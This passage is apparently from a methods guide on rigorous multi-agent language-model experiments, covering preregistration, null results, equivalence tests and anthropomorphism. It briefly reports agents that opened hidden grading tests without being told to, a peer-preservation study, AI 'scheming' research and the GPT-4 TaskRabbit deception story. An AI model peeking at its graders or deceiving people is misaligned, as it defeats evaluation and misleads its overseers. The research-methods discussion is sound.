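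The simulation is good evidence that a single specification can mislead, but the full range makes the answer look more arbitrary than it is. Some of the nine models may be prone to anchoring and others not, so conflicting findings could both be correct. Chance would also spread the 2,430 estimates apart even if every specification had the same true effect, and the range depends only on the two most extreme estimates. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and doesn't claim that language models do or don't anchor.

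### Drawing and reading a specification curve

A specification curve shows both the range of estimates and which analysis choices affect them. Researchers list the defensible options for each choice, remove combinations that make no sense, and estimate the effect under every remaining specification. They plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with their intervals. A grid of dots below the curve marks which options produced each estimate. If the dots for one option cluster at one end, that option affects the estimate.

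For the token study, researchers might combine three models, two layouts of the role description, two memory formats and two ways of handling refusals, which makes 24 specifications. The results in the table are invented.

| Model | Specifications | Lowest F | Median F | Highest F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| B | 8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| C | 8 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Sixteen of the 24 estimates are above 1, and every low estimate comes from model C. If the intervals agree, the researchers could claim a preference for old partners in A and B, but they would have to say that C lacks it. "Two thirds of the specifications support the claim" would be a poor summary, because adding another model like C would change the fraction.

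The 24 estimates come from only 12 sets of runs, because both treatments of refusals use the same runs, so they are not 24 independent confirmations. To test the whole curve against chance, researchers can reverse the sign of F in randomly chosen runs, apply each reversal in every specification that uses the run, and redraw the curve. They repeat this thousands of times and count how often the median is at least as high as the original curve's median.

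Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, drew such a curve for a published study. In that study, a language model predicted people's answers to a political survey from their other answers. The pattern of associations among the predicted answers correlated at 0.72 with the pattern among the real ones. When Cummins repeated the procedure with 66 specifications and a smaller sample of 500 respondents, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

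Only 53 of the 66 specifications appear on that curve. With the other 13, models refused to predict a person's gender, age or race too often for the analysis to work. When Cummins left out those three questions, all 66 were usable and the range widened to between 0.01 and 0.86. Researchers should report how many specifications failed and why. Cummins also warns against assuming that results from survey answers carry over to simulations of agents.

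Ye and colleagues likewise argue that a claim about simulated agents should be no stronger than the robustness tests behind it. In their experiments, a change of layout lowered cooperation by 76 points in GPT-5.2. The same change produced a gap of about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. A team that tested the layout only in DeepSeek would have concluded that it was harmless. The way the software presented past rounds had only small effects, so researchers can't reliably guess which parts of a simulation matter.

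Ye and colleagues separate changes to the social situation from changes to its presentation. In their simulation of a social network, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation could repost and reply to their neighbours' messages. When the researchers made connected agents slightly more alike in opinion, the share of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 46% to 54%. The claim that echo chambers form therefore applies only to certain kinds of network. If presenting the same situation as a bulleted list had caused this shift, the claim would have depended on a detail unrelated to echo chambers.

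They recommend that researchers register in advance which variations they will run and what results would count as preserving the claim. After the runs, researchers would label the claim robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. They ask for modest testing when a simulation only suggests hypotheses, more when it is meant to explain a mechanism, and the most when it is meant to guide policy. Adjusting the amount of testing in this way keeps the work feasible, because few teams could test every part of a simulation.

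### What Vaccaro's template asks for

The first fields of the template identify the model. Researchers give the exact version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", and the date of access. For a model they run themselves, they give the file's checksum and state any compression used. They also fix the sampling settings, the maximum length of replies, the time limits and the number of retries. They copy prompts in word for word, including system messages and examples, because a summary would hide small differences that can change behaviour.

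Another field covers pilot tests. Researchers state how many prompts they tried, which models they used, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Readers should know if researchers tried fifteen prompts, because the registered prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected result, though Vaccaro doesn't regard trying that many as misconduct.

In the confirmatory part of the plan, researchers name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the test's result. They also state what they will do with refusals and unreadable replies. If an LLM judge scores the replies, they register its version and prompt, and how they will handle disagreements. They list exploratory analyses separately.

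Researchers who plan to test robustness must list every model, wording and setting beforehand and report all of them. Results from three models are much better evidence if only those three were tested than if three others were tested and left out. A plan may have stages if the rules for moving between them are fixed in advance. Vaccaro's example is to lengthen the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and to use harder questions if it is above 90%. At the end of the plan, researchers state what data and code they will share and confirm that data collection hasn't begun.

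A multi-agent plan should also name the unit of analysis and specify what happens to a run if one of its agents refuses to play.

### A short registration for the token study

All names, dates and numbers in this plan are invented.

| Field | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | Players give their long-standing partner at least 1 token more than an equally generous newcomer (main version), and at least 1 more than an equally familiar agent with which they exchanged nothing (equal contact version). |
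| Outcome | F, averaged over the eight players. The run is the unit of analysis. |
| Model | Model M, version 2026-11-02, temperature 1, at most 800 tokens per reply, full record of earlier rounds in every prompt. |
| Prompts | 24 wordings, attached word for word. Each serves for one run of each version. The order of the recipients' names is random. |
| Pilots | Nine drafts of the prompt and two models. The team dropped one model because it misread the payoffs. Five runs of the final draft gave an average F of 1.8. No pilot run enters the analysis. |
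| Stopping rule | 24 complete runs of each version, in alternating order. The team doesn't calculate F before all 48 are complete and adds none afterwards. |
| Refusals | The software repeats the prompt once. If the agent refuses again or its reply is unreadable, it keeps its tokens, so a refused final choice counts as an F of 0. If this happens in more than 10% of final choices, the verdict is "undecided". |
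| Exclusions | Only runs that the software fails to complete. The team repeats them with the same wording and reports their number. |
| Change of model | The software logs the model's identifier with every reply, and each day it repeats one saved final choice 50 times. If the identifier changes, or the average gift to the partner moves by more than 1 token from the first day, the team stops. It reports the finished runs as exploratory and starts all 48 again on the current version, under a dated amendment. |
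| Verdict | Supported if the 95% interval lies wholly above 1 in both versions, failed if it lies wholly below 1 in either, otherwise undecided. |
| Exploratory | Friendliness of messages, differences between wordings, results for two other models. |
| Sharing | All prompts, code and replies, including those from pilots. |

The number of runs follows from the standard deviations used earlier, 1.2 between runs and 0.6 between wordings. If each run has its own wording, the combined standard deviation is √(1.2² + 0.6²) = 1.34. With 24 such runs, the team has an 80% chance of getting an interval entirely above 1 if the true F is 1.8. Full support requires this result in both versions, so even if F is 1.8 in each, the chance of full support is only about 64%. A team that finds this too low should plan more runs now, because it can't add them later.

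The ban on early looks matters because repeated testing raises the false positive rate. If researchers run a test at the 5% level after collecting each fifth of the data and stop at the first significant result, that rate is about 14%.

Counting a refused final choice as 0 pulls F towards zero, which makes the claim harder to support but also easier to refute. The 10% limit prevents a large number of refusals from deciding the verdict.

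The daily check is needed because a provider can change a model without renaming it, as may have happened to Gemini 3 Flash between the original peer-preservation study and its rerun. Alternating the two versions isn't enough, because the verdict depends on the size of F in each version, and if the model changed partway through the runs, each F would combine results from two models.

Researchers can also commit to how they will word the conclusion. The plan for *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into code, included the sentence to be published under each possible verdict. The plan was independently timestamped before the random assignment was drawn. Only 19 of 108 criteria were met, and the paper reports the prediction as unsupported. In the token study, the sentence for a supported claim could be "In this game,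 agents running on Model M favoured a partner with whom they had exchanged tokens."

### What registered multi-agent studies found

Several multi-agent studies from 2026 registered their hypotheses, as did the PIMMUR team for its audit. In the largest experiment, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs in which teams of up to sixteen agents wrote software. *When Agents Coordinate* lists their eight hypotheses with the outcomes. Four were confirmed, including the prediction that message growth would stop between eight and sixteen agents. They also predicted that giving all agents a shared constant would cut the proportion of messages addressed to one named agent by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 4.1 points, so the paper reports that hypothesis as not supported. The other three results were null, inconclusive or had too few runs.

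The plan also lets readers see where Destefanis and Aste departed from it. They had planned to raise the number of runs from ten to twenty wherever the estimates were imprecise. This applied to 93 of 172 sets of runs, but they extended none. They argue, reasonably, that their main comparisons pool many sets, but they concede that some estimates are less precise than planned. They also disclose that they chose the test for one hypothesis only after the runs. That hypothesis was that naming a coordinator would help teams with conflicting information.

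Destefanis and Aste's most striking result was unplanned. In 234 runs, agents opened the hidden tests that would grade their work, although no prompt had mentioned the tests. The researchers then did 244 new runs with dummy files in place of the real ones, and an agent opened the dummy test file in 80% of these runs. They also used the new runs to repeat the comparison between teams with and without a named coordinator, and again found no difference in success. Reporting a surprise as unplanned and then collecting new data, as they did, is a good way to handle it.

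Registration can't make up for too few runs. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) tested six hypotheses about agents negotiating with an adversarial gatekeeper, mostly with five runs per version. Three were not supported. For example, one change was predicted to cut model calls by at least 40%, but the median rose from 24 to 28. For another hypothesis, success rose from one run in five to two in five, which the paper calls consistent but underpowered. Even a rise to four in five would not have been statistically significant (P = 0.21).

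The same paper counts two hypotheses as supported, one of them only in part. The partly supported hypothesis predicted that one version would get past the gatekeeper more often, but both versions succeeded in all five runs. Its support comes from other measures, the acceptance of proposals and the number of calls. The paper discloses this, so readers can judge how much the partial support should count.

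A registered study may also lose its confirmatory status. The plan for *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a study of communication between people's personal teams of agents, required certain checks to pass before its tests could count as confirmatory. The scoring program covered only some of the checks and recorded a pass. The researchers later read the transcripts for the missing check and found that it had failed. They published every test as planned but labelled all the results exploratory.

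An abstract's claim of preregistration may not hold for every study in the paper. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports four studies of ten-agent groups in a scenario of escalating coercion. The abstract calls all four preregistered, but the methods section describes the first as exploratory. That first study produced the headline finding that instructing more agents to refuse harm lowered an index of harmful group behaviour in English but raised it in Japanese. A pilot had suggested four hypotheses, none of which was supported, and nobody had predicted the reversal, so the P value of 0.038 for the Japanese result is weak evidence. A later, registered study with three model families found that the Japanese effect depended on the model.

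### Objections and replies

Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and his colleagues, who see little benefit in registration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), Horton recommends publishing all code and showing the results under many variations of the prompt. Some of these variations come from translating the prompt into another language and back, so the researcher only partly controls the wording. The token study could use this safeguard to produce its 24 wordings.

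But published code lets others repeat the version that the researchers kept without revealing the ones they discarded. Reviewers rarely have time to search for a wording under which the result disappears. Vaccaro points out that researchers who combine published studies also work with data that are very easy to reanalyse, and that registration has become widely accepted in that field for this reason. Publishing code and registering a plan work well together, and a plan like the one above takes perhaps a day to write.

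A more serious problem is that runs are cheap enough for a team to try the experiment secretly before registering it. A team could run the token study with fifty prompts, keep the one with the highest F, and register it as if it were new. A timestamp proves that the plan existed on a certain date, but not that nobody had already run the experiment. Vaccaro replies that a false statement about pilots is riskier than silence, especially if the raw records have to be public. This will deter some people, but it still relies on honesty.

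Held-out scenarios rely on it less. After the team has registered its plan, another group could write six new settings for the same game, and the team would see them only when the runs began. A prompt tuned to the original setting would have no advantage in these. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of agents that give in to a majority, used a related method. For each model, its researchers used one part of the data to choose the prompt format and checks, committed the plan to a file, and only then ran the tests on the rest. Between models, they loosened one check that the next model would have failed (it scored 0.28, and the check required 0.30). They recorded the change, so readers can discount that model's result.

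Held-out data must be plentiful, as Cummins found with two questionnaires answered by 85 people. Cummins split the people into two halves and chose the specification that best reproduced the correlation between the questionnaires in the first half. It gave 0.169, compared with 0.165 among the people. In the second half, it gave −0.02, compared with 0.357 among the people, which showed that the first match had been luck. But the human correlation had also more than doubled between the halves, so this test could have rejected a good specification too. With 500 people and the political survey, the chosen specification held up much better, with a correlation of 0.877 in the first half and 0.804 in the second.

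Registration lets researchers report surprises as long as they label them as exploratory. This answers another complaint, that early research has to explore and a fixed plan would discourage surprises. A team that has never run the token study should try out prompts freely, publish what it finds as exploratory, and register a confirmatory test only once it has a definite prediction.

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the data exist and agrees to publish the results whatever they are, which removes much of the temptation to search for a positive one. The review takes time, and the AI models in the plan may become unavailable before it ends. The first version of Horton's paper used GPT-3 models that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Fukui had to update one registration twice because of model substitutions.

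Researchers can reduce this problem by using a model they can download and keep, though the most capable models often cannot be downloaded. Otherwise, the plan can include a rule for choosing a replacement, such as the same company's newest model of the same size on the day the journal accepts the plan. The reviewers' judgement of the design then does not depend on one version of the model.

Once a model is no longer available, other teams can still rerun the experiment on its successor, but this doesn't directly test the original result. If another team finds an F of 0.3 in the successor to Model M (an invented result), the original 1.8 may still have been correct for the old version. The rerun would show that the preference didn't carry over, which anyone planning to use the new model needs to know.

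## Reading a null result

Suppose the token study ends with an average F of 0.1 (invented, like all its results below), and an ordinary test finds no statistically significant difference from zero. This is a null result, because the researchers did not detect the predicted effect. Agents may have no preference for old partners, or one too small to matter. The researchers may have had too few runs to tell. Or the experiment may have been unable to show a preference, for example because the software had dropped the record of who the partner was. Papers often report all three cases as "no effect", although only the first is a finding about agents.

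### The equivalence test

An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the effect is zero, and a weak experiment will rarely overturn that assumption whether or not it is true. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers fix a margin Δ, usually the smallest effect of interest, and start from the assumption that the true effect is at least that large in one direction or the other. They then try to reject both possibilities with two one-sided tests:

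*t*₁ = (F + Δ) / SE, against a true effect of −Δ or lower

*t*₂ = (F − Δ) / SE, against a true effect of Δ or higher

SE is the standard error, the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) explains that this is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

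In the token study, the margin Δ is 1. With a standard deviation of 1.2 over 14 runs, the standard error is 0.32 and the 90% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.67. The interval lies inside the margin, so we can reject friendship of the claimed size. We can't conclude that F is exactly zero, because a preference of half a token would also fit the data.

With a standard deviation of 3, the interval runs from about −1.3 to 1.5, and the result is inconclusive. The interval is 2.8 tokens wide and the band from −1 to 1 is only 2 wide, so the experiment could not have passed the test whatever the average F. The ordinary test gives a P of 0.76 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. The less informative experiment therefore has the higher P value, which many readers would take as stronger evidence of no effect.

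In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) found that an earlier study comparing two ways of training an image model had only about a 3% chance of passing an equivalence test, given how much the runs varied. The study had used two runs of each method, and the average scores differed by less than 0.006, within the equivalence margin of 0.01. Even if the two methods were identical, researchers would need twelve runs of each for an 80% chance of passing.

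Whether two designs count as equivalent also depends on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, a 2026 paper on language models that send each word through only some of their parts, compared ten pairs of designs. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03. The paper also included a measurably different design to show that the test could detect differences. That design's 90% interval ran from −0.041 to −0.025, so it would have counted as equivalent at 0.05, the loosest margin tried.

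A margin therefore needs a reason that doesn't come from the data being tested. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points for differences within a group of eight models, because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points.

Researchers who fixed no margin in advance can report the smallest margin their data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the token study, that margin would be 0.67 with the smaller standard deviation and 1.5 with the larger. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such figures as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence. It calls the result inconclusive rather than null where the limit was as wide as 0.427 standard deviations.

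### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. To weigh a null result, researchers can calculate

BF = probability of the data if F is 0 / probability of the data under a rival hypothesis

A value of 5 means that the data were five times as likely if F is 0. Unlike a P value, a Bayes factor can therefore count in favour of no effect. The rival has to state which values of F it expects. If it expects values spread around zero in a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and *s* is the standard error, then

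BF = √(1 + τ²/*s*²) × exp[ −(F²/2*s*²) × τ²/(τ² + *s*²) ]

The table applies this to the two versions of the token study, treating the standard deviation between runs as known. The first row uses a simpler rival hypothesis, which predicts an F of exactly 1.

| Rival hypothesis | BF in favour of zero, standard deviation 1.2 | BF in favour of zero, standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| F is exactly 1 | 49 | 1.9 |
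| F is near 0 (τ = 0.3) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| F is moderate (τ = 1) | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| F could be very large (τ = 3) | 9.0 | 3.8 |

The first row is consistent with the equivalence test, since the precise experiment gives strong evidence against an F of 1 and the noisy one gives hardly any. The last row shows how a Bayes factor can mislead. A rival hypothesis that allows very large preferences spreads its probability over values that nobody observed, so even the uninformative experiment seems to favour zero by almost four to one. Researchers should therefore choose the rival hypothesis before the runs and report the Bayes factor for several reasonable values of τ.

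Patra and Jha also warn that the two methods test different things. These Bayes factors measure the evidence for or against an effect of exactly zero, while the equivalence test checks whether an effect is too small to matter. The equivalence test suits the token study better, because that study claims an effect of at least a certain size.

### When the behaviour never occurs

For rare acts, the result may be a plain count of zero. Suppose that researchers run a market of pricing agents 50 times and the agents never collude (an invented result). If the true chance of collusion in a run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

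*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

With no collusion in 50 runs, the limit is 5.8%, so a company that ran the same market 1,000 times could still see about 58 cases. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 runs with no collusion. The *n* in the formula is the number of runs, not the number of agents.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reports such limits for a series of classic psychology experiments run on language models. In one, based on Solomon Asch's work on conformity, scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines. About a third of people go along with the group. gpt-oss-120B did so in none of 120 trials, which gives an upper limit of 3.1% (Bose uses a two-sided interval, slightly more cautious than the formula above). The trials reused items across 20 random seeds, so the true limit may be somewhat higher, but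 it is still far below the human rate.

### Could the experiment have shown the effect?

A narrow interval around zero is of little use if the agents couldn't have produced the behaviour or the software couldn't have recorded it. Researchers can check both with a positive control, an extra version of the experiment in which they instruct or reward the behaviour so strongly that it ought to appear.

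Bose's conformity experiment includes a positive control. When the prompt announced a replication of Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120B gave the group's wrong answer in 83.3% of trials. This shows that the model could conform and that the scoring could detect it, which makes the model's zero conformity without the announcement much more convincing. The announcement had almost no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. That model's conformity rate reached 46.2% only when the prompt also described it as warm and keen on group harmony. The rate was just 3.8% when Bose replaced the lines with invented symbols, so the model's zero on the invented task has no convincing positive control.

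In the token study, the researchers could promise each player two extra points for every token it gives to its old partner. F should then rise to nearly 10. If it stays near 0, either the agents have misunderstood the game or the count is wrong. But a rise that large doesn't prove that the experiment can detect a difference of 1, so a second control could tell players to give the partner exactly one token more than the newcomer. Neither control is evidence of friendship, so the researchers have to keep both out of the main analysis.

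A failed positive control can have several causes, some of which affect only the main version. One is that the model can't do the task. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a study of groups with hidden leaders, used only one model because Llama 3.3 70B had failed at the task in a pilot.

A group experiment may give a null result because agents other than the ones under study lack a necessary ability. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated an experiment in which four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product. Some know its value. The others have only the waiting time to go on, and a long wait suggests that informed customers are buying. In three small models, the informed customers made the choice that paid best only 39%, 69% and 70% of the time. The queue therefore carried little information, and uninformed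 customers could not have learned much from it, however good they were at reading queues. With the more capable Qwen-32B, informed customers chose reliably, and uninformed customers bought in 51.4% of cases after a three-week wait, compared with 1.0% when nobody was informed. Researchers should check each role separately before they conclude that agents don't learn from each other.

Refusals can hide an effect too. In another of Bose's experiments, agents divided points between two arbitrary groups. When the prompt named the study and gave no personality, gpt-oss-120B declined in 23.8% of trials, compared with about 2% when the prompt gave it a personality. Bose's software at first counted these refusals as unreadable replies because it looked for straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones. Any average over the remaining replies leaves out the choices the model would have made in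 the trials it refused, and the mix of fair and biased choices among them is unknown.

An agent can't favour a past partner it no longer remembers. In the token study, a limit on prompt length might cut the first 20 rounds without warning. Researchers can catch this by asking the player, after its final choice, how much each recipient had given. A similar doubt affects *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which found that agents on the social network Moltbook hardly adapted to each other or to feedback. The paper suggests that socialisation needs mechanisms for accumulating influence and using feedback. If the agents' software lacked these, the result reflects the software's limits more than how such agents would behave with a working memory.

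When scores are already near their maximum or minimum, an effect has no room to appear. Bose tested whether gpt-oss-120B chooses a safe option more often when a prompt describes outcomes as gains than when it describes the same outcomes as losses. People choose the safe option about 50 percentage points more often with the gain wording. The model almost always chose it with both wordings, and the gap was 2 points. Giving the model a sceptical personality lowered both rates to about 50%, which removed the ceiling, but the gap in the textbook scenario was still only 3.7 points. If the replies are independent, the 95% interval runs from about −7 to 15 points, so an effect as large as the one in people is unlikely. In an invented scenario, the same personality produced a gap of 14.4 points in the opposite direction.

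Bose calls another null, on sunk costs, the cleanest in the collection. People often continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, but the model did not do this under any version of the prompt. However, the scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, so the model seems to have chosen to stop almost every time, whether or not money had already been spent. This looks like a floor effect, and a scenario with balanced prospects would be a better test.

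The same problem could give the token study a null result that looks clean. If every player keeps all 10 final tokens, F is 0 in every run, the standard deviation is 0, and the equivalence test passes easily. This refutes the claim, because friendship was defined as giving something up. But it doesn't show whether players would favour the partner if they had to give the tokens to somebody. A version in which players can't keep the tokens would test this.

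Measurements can also be too noisy to show an effect. Zheng and colleagues gave agents a personality questionnaire before and after conversations, and they call their result for the model GLM-4.7-Flash uninformative. When that model simply took the questionnaire again, its answers changed almost as much as random answers would.

### A null for one model or prompt

Even a well-supported null covers only the conditions tested. If Bose had run the version that names the experiment on only the two Llama models, naming it would have seemed to have no effect on conformity. Zheng and colleagues found that conversation hardly changed conformity in a community grant scenario (−0.005) but lowered it in a workplace scenario (−0.072), though these tests counted agents rather than runs. The claim that agents don't favour old partners would need support from many models and wordings, with an interval inside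 the margin in each.

### When "not significant" becomes "the same"

Researchers on animal behaviour face the same difficulty. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* (Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues, 2023) examined 283 articles whose abstracts contained a negative claim based on a non-significant test. These tests were reported as "no effect" 41% of the time in the results sections, 64% of the time in the abstracts, and in 84% of the 44 titles that mentioned such a result. The wording was less cautious in the abstracts and titles, which are the parts that most people read. Farrar and colleagues point out that some of this may be loose wording by authors who know better, but someone reading only the title can't tell whether it is.

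Two examples come from the rerun experiments in *The PIMMUR Principles*. In the telephone game, the paper reports a non-significant result as "no statistical difference". In the network experiment, it calls two exponents "statistically indistinguishable", but the 90% interval for their difference reaches about 0.74. If the difference were that large, each tenfold increase in connections would cut the number of agents with that many connections by a factor about five times as large in one network as in the other, so the data don't show that the networks have the same shape. The human-for-AI swap in the peer-preservation research needs the same caution.

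Other null results rule out an effect large enough to matter. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents repeatedly chose how much risk to take, and the outcome depended on the average of their choices. People tend to move towards a partner who has just moved towards them. The coefficient for this reciprocity was −0.147 among people and −0.016 among agents, with standard errors of 0.023 and 0.010. The agents' 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.036 to 0.004, so their reciprocity is at most about a quarter of the human estimate. The agents responded weakly to the distance between the two choices, so the analysis could detect some adjustment. But all the agents ran on one model, and Okada and colleagues acknowledge that assigning them attitudes to risk may have made them less flexible than people.

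### The nulls that nobody publishes

Publication bias means that studies with positive results are more likely to be published than studies without them. Patra and Jha cite a comparison of psychology articles in which the results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of standard papers but only 44% of registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, so bias may not explain the whole gap, but a 96% success rate for ordinary research is still hard to believe. In biomedicine, 94% to 98% of papers that report P values have included at least one of 0.05 or lower every year since 1998.

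Selection also exaggerates real effects. If the true F were 0.5, a team with 14 runs and a standard deviation of 1.2 would need an average of about 0.7 to reach significance. If only significant results were published, every published estimate would be too high, and averaging them would overstate the preference by at least 40%.

Researchers surveyed in *The hidden side of animal cognition research* said that journals reject negative results and that such results are hard to interpret, since an animal can fail a task for many reasons. Both complaints apply to agents, and Vaccaro notes that discarded agent experiments often leave no trace in the published paper. When the behaviour is harmful, the incentive may instead favour null results. A developer would rather report that its agents never colluded, and the easiest way to get that result is to run a small study without a positive control.

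### Reporting a null so that others can use it

A useful report of a null result gives the estimate, its interval, the margin and the reason for it, the number of runs, and the exact model and prompts. It also gives the number of refusals and the result of the positive control. The wording of the conclusion depends on which of these restricts what the experiment can show. The results in the table are invented.

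| Result for F | Positive control | Sentence to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval from −0.47 to 0.67 | F rises to 9.5 | "In this game, agents running on Model M did not favour old partners by as much as 1 token." |
| 90% interval from −1.3 to 1.5 | F rises to 9.5 | "Our 14 runs were too few to tell whether agents favour old partners." |
| 90% interval from −0.2 to 0.3 | F stays at 0.2 | "Agents did not favour old partners even when we rewarded it, so this was not a valid test of friendship." |

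The inconclusive result in the second row is worth publishing with its data, because it can be pooled with other teams' results. If four teams each ran the same 14-run experiment on the same model version, and their combined 56 runs again had an average F of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 3, the 90% interval would shrink to between −0.57 and 0.77. The pooled data would refute a claim that no team could test with only its own 14 runs.

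## Choosing words for what the agents did

If agents gave an old partner 1.8 tokens more than a newcomer, a researcher could report that difference or write that the agents "grew attached to their partners". The second description also attributes an inner state to the agents. Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, motives or thoughts to something on evidence that doesn't establish them. The opposite mistake is to deny something a trait because it isn't human. Both are errors of inference, and researchers can address both by asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the attribution were true than if it were false.

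Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% probability that an agent has a stable preference for its partner (all numbers here are invented). Agents with such a preference write a warm message 90% of the time, and agents without it do so 80% of the time, because language models write warmly to almost anyone. A warm message therefore raises the probability only to 22%. Help that requires the agent to give something up, in an unfamiliar setting, is much better evidence. If 60% of agents with the preference help and only 10% of those without it do, seeing the agent help raises the probability from 20% to 60%, and seeing it refuse lowers the probability to 10%.

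### A film, a horse and a chimpanzee

People see motives even in the movements of simple shapes. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap like a door, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly people, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining student used almost entirely geometric terms but eventually called the large triangle "he".

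Heider and Simmel suggest that viewers thought the small triangle and the disc belonged together because the two shapes appeared, moved and left together. Someone watching a simulated town could infer a friendship from equally little evidence, such as two agents repeatedly visiting the same café. But the viewers hadn't invented everything, since the researchers had animated the shapes and had called one scene a fight themselves. Language models also produce patterns created by people, who wrote the training text.

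In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans amazed audiences by tapping out the answers to arithmetic problems. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, traced the answers to the questioner's head. Questioners bent forward slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When the count was right, they jerked their heads up a little without realising it, and Hans stopped. (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe the cue as a breath, but Pfungst tested breathing and found that it made no difference.)

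Pfungst confirmed the explanation by giving the cues on purpose. When he lowered his head slightly, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 tests. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. He could even produce the behaviour that had looked most like thinking. If he jerked his head up slightly late, Hans's hoof wavered in the air, as though the horse were unsure of the answer. An agent's "I'm torn, but I can't abandon her" may look just as convincing. If researchers can switch such sentences on and off by editing one line of the prompt, they have good evidence that the line is the cue.

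Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on "scheming" by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird", which people celebrated as an invented name. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then began a similar project with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky.

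Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, analysed more than 19,000 of Nim's sign combinations. Nim put verbs such as "tickle" before "me" or "Nim" 788 times and after them only 158 times. Simple habits of making certain signs first or last could not predict the combinations. Taken alone, these results would have made a respectable statistical case for grammar, much stronger than a collection of anecdotes.

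Terrace and his colleagues then studied three and a half hours of video that showed the teachers as well as Nim. About 34% of Nim's utterances repeated all or part of what the teacher had just signed and added nothing. The figure was 18% for children at a comparable stage, and it fell to 2% as their language developed. None of the teachers or the many expert observers had noticed how much Nim depended on the teachers' signs. Terrace recalls in Scientific American's *Project Nim* that he had watched only Nim's hands.

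According to Summerfield and colleagues, the field had also lacked a null hypothesis, a statement of what the apes would do if they had no grammar. Terrace's was that they produced suitable signs until the reward arrived. Nim's longest utterance fits this well, since its 16 signs are just "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you", repeated in various ways. Washoe signed "water bird" after someone asked "what that?" in front of a bird on water, and may simply have named the water and then the bird. Terrace and colleagues point out that one anecdote isn't enough to choose between the two readings. Researchers would need to know whether Washoe regularly put a describing sign before the sign for the thing it described.

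Nim did learn 125 signs, so the mistake was calling his combinations of them sentences. The evidence about other apes was thinner because it came from a few films, though in one of these all 35 of Washoe's combinations followed a similar utterance or a prompt from the teacher.

Summerfield and colleagues describe a close parallel in AI. Many people have repeated the story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit and falsely claimed to be blind, often without mentioning that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. Researchers running multi-agent experiments can avoid such omissions by publishing every prompt along with the replies. They can also follow Terrace and count how many of an agent's affectionate phrases had already appeared in its instructions or in its partner's last message.

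### Explanations that compete with a social motive

Animal psychologists have a rule for such cases called Morgan's canon, which Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. It forbids explaining an act by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would be enough. Many researchers treat it as a preference for simple explanations, although Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". It is also unclear what counts as simple, because the explanation with the fewest mental processes may require the most evolutionary changes (*Morgan's canon*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

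The encyclopedia describes a more modest use of the canon that suits language models well. If researchers already know that a species has some basic ability, they should rule it out as the explanation for a behaviour before proposing a more sophisticated ability. Language models are known to follow instructions, play roles, continue stories and agree with people. Each of these tendencies could make an agent favour its old partner in the token study.

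| Explanation | Why the partner would get more | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | A line in the prompt reads like a request for loyalty | The preference disappears without the line and reverses when the line asks for the opposite |
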